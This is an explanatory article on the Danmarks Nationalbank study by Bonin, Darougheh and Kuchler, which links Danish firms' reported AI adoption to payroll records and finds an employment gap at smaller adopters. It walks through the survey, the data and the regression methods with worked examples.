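# AI adoption and employment in Danish firms: the Danmarks Nationalbank study of September 2026

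## What did the study ask, and what did it find?

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), by Simone Maria Bonin, Saman Darougheh and Andreas Kuchler, is a study of how employment at Danish firms changed after they began using artificial intelligence. The three authors work at Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, which published the study on 16 September 2026 as Working Paper No. 223. They linked an official survey, in which firms report whether they use AI, to a monthly register of every wage payment in the Danish economy.

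Bonin and colleagues compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 (the 2023 adopters), the earliest group whose start the survey can date, with surveyed firms that report no AI use (the non-adopters). By late 2025, employment at the adopters was about 11% below its pre-2023 path, relative to non-adopters. The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time jobs. It arose because these firms hired less, and it is largest in occupations whose tasks AI systems can do. The study found no effect on wages and, so far, no visible effect on employment in Denmark as a whole. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm's decisions about AI use and staffing are probably part of one overall strategy.

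The bank's working papers often describe research still under way, and their conclusions are the authors' own, not necessarily the bank's. The same three economists presented an earlier version of this paper at a Bank of England conference on 24 June 2026. Those slides, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *Prompting Change* (2026), reported that adopters' employment fell about 8% below its earlier path over two years. The September paper puts the two-year fall at about 6%. Its central result is about firm size, which was not among the main findings in June.

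On the day of the working paper, the bank also released an analysis for general readers, *Kunstig intelligens og arbejdsmarkedet: Omstillingen er begyndt* ("Artificial intelligence and the labour market: the transition has begun"), by Darougheh, Asbjørn Klein, Kuchler and Morten Spange. The bank made a podcast episode about it, *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). According to the web page of an earlier analysis, *Artificial intelligence can boost productivity in the Danish economy*, the bank aims its analyses at people with a broad interest in economic and financial matters and may include its own recommendations in them.

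The working paper and the analysis are easy to confuse in the press coverage. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) kept them separate, attributing the firm-size result to the working paper and the slower growth among younger and more educated workers to the analysis. The headline of B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026), a news agency report in a Danish tabloid, was that AI makes Danish firms hire fewer people, a stronger claim than the one in the working paper. In *Nationalbanken*, an article for the business daily *Børsen*, Myllerup (2026) wrote that AI's effect had until then been hard to find in Danish labour-market figures. He also reported that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, would not call the result a sign that AI has begun to take Danish jobs.

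### Why the answer was not obvious

Economists who study automation usually start by dividing a company's work into tasks. In an example from NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a shirt company has to design, knit and sell its shirts and keep its accounts, and for each task it chooses between people and machines or software. When AI takes over a task, the company needs fewer people for it. This is the replacement effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*.

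The same change also saves money. A firm with lower costs can cut its prices or accept work it used to turn down, and if it then sells more, it needs more people for the work AI does not do. This is the expansion effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. We can't tell from theory alone which of the two effects is larger. In an article on automation and new tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that automation may reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity. So even if a manager truthfully reports that AI has made the firm more efficient, we can't tell from that whether the firm will hire.

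For example, two hypothetical firms each have 20 employees and buy the same AI assistant, which lets a worker finish 25% more jobs in a year.

The first firm keeps the books for 400 shops in one town. Each bookkeeper used to handle 20 shops and can now handle 25. The firm lowers its fee, but the town has no other shops to win as clients, and the existing clients don't need more bookkeeping. The firm now needs 16 bookkeepers instead of 20.

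The second firm has 20 employees who each build ten websites a year, 200 in all. With the assistant, each employee builds 12.5. The firm cuts its price by a fifth, and small traders who couldn't afford a website before start ordering them. Orders rise to 300, which takes 24 employees, so the firm hires four more people.

If orders had risen only to 250, the website firm would have stayed at 20 people. Whether staffing rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. If labour is a firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the assistant multiplies the number of staff it needs by 1.25 raised to the power ε − 1, where ε is the elasticity. In the bookkeepers' case, the elasticity is zero and the result is 0.8, or 16 people out of 20. At an elasticity of one, staffing does not change. The website firm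 has an elasticity of about 1.8, so it needs more staff. Real firms have other costs and may keep part of the saving as profit, so the elasticity at which staffing stays the same varies, but the same reasoning applies.

It also holds in richer models. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and found that the number of workers AI displaces depends on the elasticity of demand. Counterintuitively, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of a human wage, but by 9.2 points when it cost as much as a person, because at equal cost firms had no savings with which to expand. Firms dismissed nobody in the equal-cost case, and the entire effect came through hiring. The simulation shows that employment can fall considerably without layoffs, though it is not evidence about Denmark.

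Real-world evidence from before September 2026 was mixed. Moder and Pommer (2026), in *AI and the US labour market*, an article in the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin*, sorted American occupations by the risk that AI will replace their workers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% on average in the high-risk group, which includes graphic designers and economists. It rose by 13% in the low-risk group, which includes electricians and high school teachers. The article also cites European surveys in which firms that use AI heavily are more likely than others to be hiring. These findings can both be true, because the American figures describe occupations and the European ones describe firms.

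The expansion may also happen at firms other than the one that bought the tool. Abildgren and Jensen (2026), in *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi*, the full Danish text of the bank's earlier analysis, argue that productivity gains raise demand throughout an economy through higher wages and profits, more investment and lower prices. They note that Danish employment has never been higher, after a century and a half of repeated technological shocks. But they worry that in the shorter run, jobs could disappear faster than workers can move to new tasks. A firm could therefore employ fewer people after adopting AI while the country employs just as many, and Bonin and colleagues treat the effects on the firm and on the country as separate questions.

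### How the paper counts jobs and measures change

The paper counts employment in full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is the amount of work in one full-time job, so two half-time workers count as one. Smaller adopters are the 2023 adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs, and large adopters are those with 100 or more. A restaurant chain with 150 people on short shifts may well have fewer than 100 FTEs.

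A firm's employment changes through hires and separations, which include resignations, retirements and firings. Suppose three of a firm's 20 bookkeepers resign or retire each year, and the firm used to replace all three. If it now hires only one a year, it will have 16 bookkeepers after two years without firing anyone. The headcount would be the same if the firm had kept replacing everyone who left but fired four people. To tell these cases apart, researchers need records of who joined and who left, which the Danish register contains.

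Bonin and colleagues estimate each firm's employment trend before 2023 and extend it forward as a benchmark, the firm's pre-trend. A firm can be below its pre-trend without having shrunk. For example, if a firm had 50 FTEs at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 4% a year, its pre-trend would be about 56 FTEs at the end of 2025. If it had 50 FTEs then, it would be 11% below its pre-trend but the same size as three years earlier.

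The abstract and introduction make clear that the 11% is the gap between adopters' employment and its pre-trend path. The summary on the paper's cover is a little misleading because it says adopters "reduced employment growth by 11 per cent", which a reader could take to mean that growth fell from 4% to 3.56%. That would be a much smaller effect, leaving the invented firm with 55.5 FTEs at the end of 2025, less than one job short of its pre-trend.

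Employment at non-adopters also departed from its pre-trend, because conditions changed after 2022. The employment gap is how much further adopters fell below their own pre-trend. If non-adopters were 2% below their pre-trend and adopters 13% below theirs, the gap would be about 11%.

Some of the results are in log points. A change in log points is 100 times the natural logarithm of the new level divided by the old. For small changes, this is close to the percentage change (a fall of 2 log points is a fall of 1.98%), but the difference grows for larger changes. By late 2025, smaller adopters were about 16 log points below their pre-trends. That is a shortfall of 14.8% (e^−0.16 ≈ 0.852), which the paper rounds to 15%.

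Log points are useful when researchers average changes over many firms. If one firm halves in size and another doubles, the percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average to a rise of 25%, even though doubling reverses halving. In log points, the changes are −69 and +69, which average to zero.

An AI-exposed occupation is one whose tasks overlap strongly with what AI systems can do. Researchers measure this overlap with published indices, such as the one by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. Bonin and colleagues found that the mix of occupations at firms that adopt AI closely matches such an index, which gave them some confidence in the firms' survey answers. Most of these indices were first based on American jobs, so researchers need an extra step to apply them to Denmark. Statistics Denmark's *Large language models and the Danish labour market*, for example, merges scores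 from a study of the American labour market with Danish administrative records.

A job with a high exposure score will not necessarily disappear. In Moder and Pommer's example, a computer programmer and a computer science teacher have the same exposure, but the teacher is less likely to be replaced because AI complements more of a teacher's work. Renault (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), considered both exposure and complementarity and concluded that most Danes stand to benefit from AI, while around a fifth of the workforce is at risk of losing their jobs to it. In the breakdown given by Abildgren and Jensen, jobs at risk of disappearing make up about 21% of Danish employment and are mainly administrative jobs in private firms and the public sector. Another 43% are jobs whose content AI may change,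 such as those in teaching, research and health care. The remaining 36%, such as jobs on farms and building sites and in hotels, have very little exposure. These forecasts are based on the content of jobs, not on what employers have done.

### Why Denmark

Denmark has a larger share of firms using AI than any other EU country, about double the EU average according to the June slides. This early and widespread use helps the study because employment adjusts slowly, and only firms that adopted AI some years ago have had time to show a response. However, Bonin and colleagues consider AI so common by 2025 that firms still without it are no longer a credible comparison group for new adopters, which is one reason they look at firms that started in 2023.

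The matched employer–employee register links each wage payment to a worker and a firm, so the authors can follow a firm's staff from month to month and see which kinds of worker it stopped hiring. When they repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, which research of this kind usually uses, the estimates were too imprecise to show anything. According to B.T., the bank's press release said that nobody in Denmark or abroad could previously obtain this kind of firm-level evidence in the same way.

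The third reason is the labour market. Denmark's "flexicurity" model combines a flexible labour market with retraining and income support during short spells of unemployment. Abildgren and Jensen expect it to make adjustment to new technology easier, and they cite an IMF index of readiness for AI on which Denmark ranks second out of 174 countries. Where firms and workers adjust quickly, an effect of AI should also become visible sooner, which is partly why Moder and Pommer chose the United States for their analysis. But findings from such a country may not apply elsewhere. Where firms took up AI later, or where people change jobs less readily, the same tools could produce a different pattern, or a similar one some years afterwards.

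## How do the researchers know which firms adopted AI, and when?

Bonin and colleagues know which firms use AI only from Statistics Denmark's yearly survey of firms' use of IT, because the wage register contains nothing about a firm's software.

### The survey of IT use

Statistics Denmark has run this survey since 1998. It covers private firms with at least ten full-time employees in manufacturing, utilities, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, IT and media, and business services. It excludes farming, fishing, mining, finance and public employers, according to Statistics Denmark's documentation, *ICT Use in Enterprises*, so the study does not cover hospitals, state schools or banks.

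Statistics Denmark includes every firm with at least 100 employees and draws a sample of smaller firms within each industry and size group, according to its web page on the same survey, *ICT usage in enterprises*. The 2026 sample had 4,152 firms. Some had closed or gone bankrupt, and 4,010 of the remaining 4,120 answered, or 97%, which is a very high rate for a business survey. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate Danish survey about AI, which 23% of the firms approached completed in 2023 and 19% in 2024. When most firms don't reply, those that do may be unusually interested in the subject, but this is much less of a worry when 97% reply.

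The AI question is, in translation, "Does the firm use any of the following artificial intelligence technologies?" A firm counts as an AI user if it says yes to at least one technology on the list. The table shows the listed technologies and the share of firms that ticked each one, from *Virksomhedernes anvendelse af AI 2023-2025* (2025), a fact sheet by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish government's digitalisation agency.

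| Use of AI (% of firms with ten or more employees) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing written text or speech | 5 | 18 | 31 |
| Analysing text | 6 | 17 | 29 |
| Generating images, video or sound | not asked | not asked | 18 |
| Converting speech into machine-readable code | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Automating workflows | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Machine learning | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Identifying objects or people in images | 4 | 6 | 7 |
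| Autonomous robots and other self-moving machines | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Statistics Denmark defines AI broadly, as software that analyses data and uses it to solve problems and find patterns. Its examples include chatbots, automated marketing and computer-generated annual reports. An estate agent who drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a factory that sorts parts with a camera both count as AI users.

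### Dating a firm's first use

Bonin and colleagues work out when a firm started using AI by comparing its answers from one year to the next. If a firm said no in 2022 and yes in 2023, it started between the two surveys. If it said yes in both years, it started earlier, at an unknown date. If it said yes in 2023 but was not in the 2022 survey, the researchers can't tell whether its use of AI was new. Smaller firms move in and out of the sample, but most stay for more than one year, and 78% of the firms in the 2026 sample had also been in the 2025 sample.

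This method needs survey data on AI use for every year, and most of Europe has none for 2022. EU countries base their surveys on a common questionnaire, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped the AI questions from it that year. In a country that followed Eurostat, a firm that answered no in 2021 and yes in 2023 could have started using AI at any time between the two surveys. Statistics Denmark chose to keep asking about AI in 2022.

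Danish firms were also asked about AI in 2021, but the question was framed differently, so Bonin and colleagues start their series in 2022. The published share of firms using AI fell from 24% in 2021 to 15% in 2023. It is very unlikely that more than a third of users gave up AI in those two years, so much of the fall probably came from the new wording. Since 2022 is the first usable year, 2023 is the first year in which the researchers can date a firm's start. A "first" use therefore means the first since 2022, and a firm that tried AI in 2019 and dropped it could still count as a 2023 adopter.

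The exact months are less clear. Statistics Denmark gives January as the survey's reference period. If firms answered for that month, one that said no in 2022 and yes in 2023 started using AI between January 2022 and January 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But in the June slides, which describe an earlier version of the study, Bonin and colleagues used the surveys of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and recorded adopters' status "as per Jan. 2024". That would fit firms that started during 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The two versions may have used different cutoff dates for adoption.

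A year's difference matters here because firms' use of AI was changing quickly. Statistics Denmark's bulletin *Dataanalyse udføres i 40 pct. af virksomhederne* (2023) reported that 48% of the firms using AI in 2023 automated workflows with it and 46% used machine learning. According to its table, only about a third used AI to produce text or speech. A year later, that was the most common use. So if the adopters are firms that first reported using AI in the 2023 survey, many of them may have started with something other than a chatbot. But these figures include firms that had used AI for years, and new adopters may have been more likely to use it for text.

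### Why the study starts with early adopters

If the researchers had instead followed firms that started using AI in 2025, they would have had less than a year of data after adoption, because their data end late that year. If the gap grew at an even pace, the 6% found after two years would have been about 3% after one, which is easy to miss when firms' employment goes up and down for many other reasons.

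They would also have struggled to find firms without AI to compare with. By 2025, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 79% of firms in information and communication used AI, as did 75% of all firms with 250 or more employees. A software company that still used no AI in 2025 was unusual, perhaps because its managers were slow to try new things or it was short of money, and either could affect hiring. In 2023, only 34% of firms in information and communication used AI, so not using it was still normal.

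Starting in 2023 doesn't fully remove this problem. The June slides describe the comparison group as "never-adopters", and firms that still had not adopted AI by 2025 are a more select group than those that had not adopted it in 2023.

### The wage register and the sample

According to the June slides, the researchers take each firm's employment, hires, separations and wages from the wage register, which the slides call the BFL register. In principle, someone on a firm's payroll in March but not in February is a hire, and someone on it in February but not in March is a separation. Because the counts come from payroll records, a manager who exaggerates the firm's use of AI cannot distort them. The researchers can also keep following a small firm's employment after the firm drops out of the survey sample.

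For the earlier version of the study, Bonin and colleagues built a monthly panel from 2018 to 2025. They could match 4,468 surveyed firms to the registers, and compared them with all 45,445 Danish firms with ten or more employees. The matched firms were a tenth of that group but employed 746,802 people, almost a third of its workers, as one would expect from a survey that includes every large firm.

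The matched firms differed from Danish firms as a whole in several ways:

| June 2026 version | All firms with 10+ employees | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 50 | 59 |
| Share of firms that export | 35% | 54% |
| Average age of firm | 20 years | 22 years |
| Women among workers | 50% | 36% |
| Workers with a long higher education | 15% | 12% |
| Average age of workers | 41 | 40 |

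The average of 59 employees per firm is probably weighted, since 746,802 workers in 4,468 firms comes to 167 per firm. Large firms are heavily overrepresented in the survey, and the researchers used weights to make the sample representative of the survey's population, so each small firm stands for many others like it.

Most of the other differences probably come from the industries the survey leaves out. Danmarks Statistik put 15% of firms in 2023 at 2,750, so the survey represents about 18,000 firms, far fewer than the 45,445 in the larger group. If that group includes care homes, schools and other employers outside the survey, this would explain why it has more women and more graduates. The study's results apply to private firms outside farming and finance. About a third of the workers in those firms are women, and the results don't apply to the whole Danish labour market.

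### Which firms use AI, and for what

Bonin and colleagues report that the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The June slides put the latest share at 41%, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen reports 12% for 2023 and 42% for 2025. Its fact sheet has the same 2023 figures for each separate use of AI as Danmarks Statistik's *Flere virksomheder anvender kunstig intelligens* (2025), where the total is 15%, so the two offices must have combined the answers differently. Whichever figures are right, the share roughly tripled in two years.

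The share has kept rising since, reaching 59% in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a news agency report on Statistics Denmark's new figures. The same number appeared a day later on the podcast page of Danmarks Nationalbank and in Politiken's *Nu ser Nationalbanken konsekvenserne af kunstig intelligens på danske arbejdspladser* (2026). Both described it as the share of all Danish firms, but it excludes the smallest ones. In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

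Most of the growth in AI use involved text. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of firms producing text or speech with AI rose by 26 percentage points and the share analysing text by 23, while the share using machine learning rose by only six. The business functions for which firms used AI also changed. In 2023, 38% of AI users applied it to accounting and financial management, 34% to IT security and 24% to marketing and sales. By 2024, marketing and sales came first with 34%, and IT security had fallen to 22%. The number of firms using AI had nearly doubled, so the change may be due more to new users than to changes among existing ones.

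Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. In 2023, 10% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 45% of firms with 250 or more. By 2025 the shares were 37% and 75%. Adoption varies just as much between industries. In construction, only 2% of firms used AI in 2023, and 24% did in 2025.

Pulito and colleagues looked more closely at which kinds of firms adopt AI. They linked survey answers from 2023 and 2024 to register data from 2022 to describe the firms as they were before the survey. They also separated generative AI, which produces text and images, from what they call core AI (machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition). Among firms in the same industry and region, a firm with 10% more employees was about half a percentage point more likely to use core AI, and the relationship between size and adoption was stronger for generative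 AI. Firms that already stored their information digitally were also considerably more likely to adopt AI.

Core AI was more common in firms with many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, while generative AI was more common in firms with many graduates in other subjects. An engineering company with its own data scientists and a communications agency with many humanities graduates might both report using AI in the official survey, but they probably use it for very different work.

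Pulito and colleagues report that core AI is most common in the smallest firms, at about 40%, and that only about 20% of firms with more than 100 employees use it. The claim about the smallest firms is hard to believe because it seems to contradict their own summary table, where core AI users have 63 employees on average and other firms about 25. The official survey also shows use rising steadily with firm size.

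The evidence on whether productivity predicts AI adoption is mixed. The June slides list productivity, size and education as predictors. Pulito and colleagues found that value added per worker made little difference once they accounted for a firm's other characteristics. The September paper lists size, education and being in an AI-exposed industry, but not productivity.

### Can we trust the answers?

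Bonin and colleagues give three reasons to believe the survey. The simplest is that firms usually give the same answer from year to year. If managers had answered at random and 15% had said yes each year, only 15% of the firms that said yes one year would have said yes again the next. But most firms that report using AI keep reporting it. Managers are therefore unlikely to be answering carelessly, though someone who misunderstands the question can misunderstand it in the same way every year.

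The second reason is the match with the exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a paper on firms that substitute AI for labour, describes indices of this type as linking what AI can do to the abilities that occupations require. Felten, Raj and Seamans started with 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, from an American government database of occupations. They surveyed people about how closely each ability is related to various applications of AI, such as language modelling or image recognition, which gave each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is the average of its abilities' scores, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in that occupation:

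exposure of an occupation = sum of (weight × ability score) ÷ sum of weights

For example, suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with a score of 0.9 and physical strength with a score of 0.1. An accountant's job puts a weight of 4 on comprehension and 1 on strength, so its exposure is (3.6 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.74. A scaffolder's job has the reverse weights, so its exposure is 0.26. The real index is then rescaled so that an average occupation scores around zero. Their 2023 version, which Bonin and colleagues use, applies the method to generative AI.

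The June slides plot this index against how concentrated each occupation is in firms that have adopted AI. Occupations with higher scores are more concentrated in those firms. This is useful evidence because the index was built from descriptions of American jobs, without any Danish survey answers. If the survey answers were meaningless, firms that answered yes and firms that answered no would employ much the same mix of occupations.

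However, the match only shows that the firms that say yes are the sort one would expect to use AI. A law firm that doesn't use AI but says yes to look modern would still improve the match, because it has many exposed jobs. The choice of index also matters. Pulito and colleagues tested several against their own survey and found that the approach of Felten and his co-authors predicted adoption better than an index based on patents or one focused on large language models.

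The third reason is that firms do not seem to be boasting. About half of the adopters report that AI has not yet been profitable, which they would be unlikely to say if they were trying to impress. Danmarks Statistik found similar restraint in 2024, when 70% of AI users said that it had made their work more efficient but only 34% said that it had increased their earnings. Even honest managers could be wrong about how much their staff use AI, but Pulito and colleagues have some reassuring evidence from a separate survey of Danish workers, whose reports of AI use at work agreed closely with what firms reported.

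The bigger weakness is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. A 40-person company where one employee writes newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. When Denmark's business promotion board asked small and medium-sized firms about their use over the previous six months, 44% had worked with AI, but only 10% had implemented it systematically and 2% had developed their own AI solutions (Erhvervsfremmebestyrelsen, 2026). These firms are not the same as those in the official survey, but the figures suggest that many firms that answer yes use AI fairly lightly. In the survey used by Pulito and colleagues, about half of the firms with core AI had only one of the four technologies in that category.

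Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. An employee can open a free chatbot in a browser without asking anyone, and it is unclear whether the firm then "uses" AI. In the same survey, 23% of respondents did not know whether their firm had adopted core AI, and Pulito and colleagues counted these firms as non-adopters. About half of the firms reported using generative AI in 2024, when the official figure for AI of any kind was 28%. Pulito and colleagues think the survey's higher figure may include individual employees' use of public tools such as ChatGPT.

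Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the definition and sample used. Lodefalk, Nordas and colleagues (2025) compare three estimates for Denmark in *Who adopts AI?*, earlier slides from the same project: 28% from Eurostat, 31 to 56% from their own survey, and 70% from the consulting firm McKinsey. Some of the non-adopters in the central bank's study probably had employees who used AI without the firm's knowledge, which could make the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters too small.

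## How are adopters compared with other firms?

Firms that used AI were much bigger on average than other firms. In 2023, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the largest firms in the survey were more than four times as likely to use AI as the smallest. Comparing staff numbers at firms with and without AI would therefore make AI appear to have created many jobs, but most AI users had probably been bigger long before they used any. Their staff were also more educated, so a change in the demand for graduates would affect them more than other firms, whether or not they used AI.

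Comparing growth instead of size solves part of the problem, since firms with 500 and 20 employees can both grow by 3%. But growth also varies by industry from year to year, and some industries adopted AI much faster than others, so a difference in growth between adopters and other firms may partly reflect their industries.

In 2023, 34% of firms in information and communication used AI, compared with 2% in construction. Suppose each industry has 100 firms and AI has no effect on staffing in either, but a slump cuts employment by 10% at every firm in information and communication, while employment in construction stays the same. Of the 36 AI users, 34 are in the industry with the slump, so the average AI user loses 9.4% of its staff. Of the 164 other firms, 66 are in that industry, so their average loss is 4.0%. Pooling all 200 firms would show that AI users lost 5.4 percentage points more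 than the rest, even though AI caused none of the difference.

As Bonin and colleagues noted in their June slides, AI reached most firms at the same time, so comparing only adopters before and after 2023 would mix the effect of AI with everything else happening in the economy. Interest rates, for example, rose steeply in 2022 and 2023.

### Other firms or the firm's own past

To estimate how a firm's employment would have developed without AI, researchers can use employment at other firms in the same months or the firm's own earlier employment. Leavitt (2026) explains in *Beyond Pretrends*, a paper on statistical methods, how each comparison can mislead. Other firms might have developed differently anyway. Using the firm's own past avoids that problem, but conditions may have changed since then.

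Bonin and colleagues use both. Their approach fits a two-stage procedure that Leavitt describes and developed with Hatfield. The researcher first predicts each group's outcome from data that predate the event. The researcher then measures the prediction error for the comparison group, which the event did not affect, and corrects the other group's result by that amount.

The best-known version is difference-in-differences. It predicts no change, so the comparison group's prediction error is its actual change over the period. The same procedure works with more elaborate predictions, including one based on each firm's own trend.

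The corrected result measures the effect of the event only if, without the event, the predictions would have been equally wrong, on average, for both groups. Bonin and colleagues would need this assumption to say that AI produced the gap, but they report the gap without claiming a causal effect.

### From one firm's payroll to a gap

The researchers first estimate each firm's pre-trend from its employment in 2021 and 2022. In the June version, this trend was a straight line through the logarithm of the firm's FTEs, which corresponds to growth at a constant percentage rate. For each month, the researchers subtract the trend value from the firm's actual log employment and multiply by 100. The result is the firm's deviation from its own trend in log points.

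Measuring each firm's percentage departure from its own trend line accounts for differences in size. A firm with 500 FTEs and a firm with 20 have the same departure if both are 5% below their lines, even though the larger firm is about 25 jobs short and the smaller firm is one job short. It also accounts for steady differences in growth. If adopters had always grown faster than other firms, their lines would be steeper, and they would have to keep growing faster to stay on them.

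Next, the researchers compare adopters' departures from their lines with those of non-adopters in the same industry and month. They call each such group of firms a cell. One cell might be all the surveyed accountancy firms in March 2024. In the invented slump, every firm in information and communication would be 10% below its line, whether or not it used AI, so the gap between adopters and non-adopters in that industry would be zero.

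The drawback is that an industry drops out of the comparison if none of its surveyed firms adopted AI in 2023. Only 2% of construction firms used AI that year, so many of the narrower building trades probably had no adopters. The results must depend mostly on industries with a fair number of both adopters and non-adopters, such as IT and business services.

### An example with two firms

Suppose two architecture firms are in the same cell. One adopted AI in 2023 and the other never did.

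| Invented example | Adopter | Non-adopter |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs at the end of 2022 | 40 | 20 |
| Yearly growth before 2023 | 5% | 2% |
| FTEs predicted for the end of 2025 | 46.3 | 21.2 |
| Actual FTEs at the end of 2025 | 42 | 21 |
| Departure from own path, in log points | −9.8 | −1.1 |

The adopter's predicted employment is 40 × 1.05³, or 46.3 FTEs. It actually has 42, and the natural logarithm of 42 ÷ 46.3 is −0.098, so its departure is −9.8 log points. The same calculation for the non-adopter gives −1.1. The employment gap is the difference between the two, −8.7 log points, or about 8.3%. If the adopter had fallen short of its predicted employment by the same percentage as the non-adopter, it would have 45.8 FTEs, almost four more than it has.

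Yet both firms grew by exactly 5% over the three years, the adopter by two full-time jobs and the non-adopter by one. The 8.3% gap exists only because the adopter had been growing faster before 2023 and didn't keep it up. Leavitt would advise caution in a case like this, because the adopter kept pace with the other firm but ended up with almost a tenth fewer staff than if its earlier growth had continued. Whether it lost anything depends largely on whether that growth would have lasted.

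In the earlier version of the study, from June, Bonin and colleagues showed that employment had risen at both adopters and non-adopters, and asked whether it had risen less at adopters. But the September abstract mentions "shrinking AI adopters", and the smaller adopters may actually have lost staff. A firm that is 16 log points below its line after three years has fewer staff than it started with, unless the line was rising by at least 5.5% a year.

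### The regression in the June slides

With thousands of firms, the researchers make the comparison with a regression, which estimates all the monthly gaps together. The June 2026 slides give the equation for the earlier version of the study:

Ỹ(f, t) = δ(industry of f) + δ(size of f) + μ(t) + Σ β(τ) × AI(f) × 1[t = τ] + ε(f, t)

The sum Σ runs over every month τ in the data except January 2023.

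| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f and t | a firm and a month |
| Ỹ(f, t) | the firm's departure from its own path in that month |
| δ(industry of f) | a constant for each industry, using detailed six-digit codes |
| δ(size of f) | a constant for each size group |
| μ(t) | a constant for each month, the same for all firms |
| AI(f) | 1 for a 2023 adopter, 0 for a firm that never adopted |
| 1[t = τ] | 1 if t is the month τ, otherwise 0 |
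| β(τ) | the employment gap in month τ |
| ε(f, t) | whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

The sum adds at most one β for each month. In March 2024, for example, the term 1[t = τ] is zero unless τ is March 2024, so only that month's β remains. An adopter's departure includes this β, but a non-adopter's does not because its AI(f) is zero. β is therefore the average difference between the two groups in that month, after allowing for industry and size. If the two architecture firms were the only firms in the data, β for December 2025 would be about −0.087.

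The gap in January 2023, the reference month, is zero by definition, and each of the other βs shows how much the gap in its month differs from that. Plotted in order, the βs show when the gap opened and how fast it grew. In the slides, the βs for the months before 2023 are centred on zero. The September paper similarly reports that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023. This is partly automatic, because when a straight line is fitted to a firm's past employment, the deviations from the line average zero over the same period.

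To calculate Ỹ, the researchers remove each firm's trend and its "firm × calendar-month" effects, which are separate constants for the firm's Januaries, its Februaries, and so on. These constants account for seasonal patterns. For example, if a seaside hotel has 30 FTEs every January and 50 every July, the researchers compare each July with the hotel's other Julys, so that its usual summer hiring and autumn cuts don't look like growth and decline.

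Each firm's value of AI(f) stays the same over time. The June version compared 2023 adopters with firms that never adopted, so it left out firms that started using AI in 2024 or 2025. If the researchers had counted those firms as non-adopters, and AI had slowed their hiring too, the comparison group would have shown slower hiring and the gap would have been smaller.

The researchers also used the equation with hourly wages, and with the logarithms of quarterly hires and separations, as the outcome. They may have chosen quarters because many small firms hire nobody in a given month, and zero has no logarithm.

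The main estimates in the June version describe the average firm, because they use the survey weights and don't give firms more influence for having more workers. Suppose nine adopters are each expected to have 20 FTEs but are 15 log points below that, while a tenth is expected to have 1,000 and does. The average gap is −13.5 log points, or about 13%, but the ten firms together are only about 25 FTEs short of the expected 1,180, or 2%. So a gap of 8% or 11% at the average adopter doesn't mean that adopters as a group employ 8% or 11% fewer people. The researchers also tried weighting firms by their employment.

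The second choice concerns the margin of error. If a firm is 5% below its path in March, it will probably be about 5% below in April too, because most of the same people still work there. Thirty-six months of data from one firm therefore contain much less information than one month from each of 36 firms. Bonin and colleagues "cluster" the standard errors by firm, which allows for all the months of a firm's data to be related to each other. If they treated every month as independent evidence, their estimates would look far more precise than they are.

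### What changed by September

The September paper keeps the basic approach of the June version but differs in at least two ways, one of which is the period used for the trend. The slides describe a "pre-2023" trend, from a monthly panel that begins in 2018, but don't give the trend's starting year. In the September paper, Bonin and colleagues base the trend on each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022.

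This choice can matter a lot for individual firms. Suppose a firm grew by 1% a year until the end of 2020 and then by 6% a year. A line based only on 2021 and 2022 would rise by 6% a year, and a line fitted to all five years would be flatter. If the firm's growth then returned to 1% a year, after three years it would be about 13% below the steeper line and less far below the flatter one. The shorter period better reflects the firm's growth just before 2023, but it gives more weight to two years that may have been unusual.

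The other difference is how the researchers deal with industries. In the June equation, each industry's constant is the same in every month, and each month's constant is the same in every industry, so neither can account for a slump in one industry in one year. In the example with information and communication and construction, the false gap of 5.4 points would end up in β. The September paper removes that gap by comparing firms within industry-by-month cells. According to the slides, the aim was to compare firms "within industry and size cells", so the printed equation may be a simplified version of what the researchers ran in June.

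The paper's introduction describes the cells by industry and month and does not mention firm size. Ignoring size would matter if small firms generally did worse after 2022 than large firms in the same industry. But that would probably not create a gap by itself, since adopters tend to be larger.

The two-year estimate fell from about 8% to about 6%. The new trend period, the new cells and possibly a different cutoff date for adoption could each have contributed, but the two published results don't show how much each one did. The two-percentage-point change roughly indicates how much the estimate depends on such decisions.

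### Why monthly records matter

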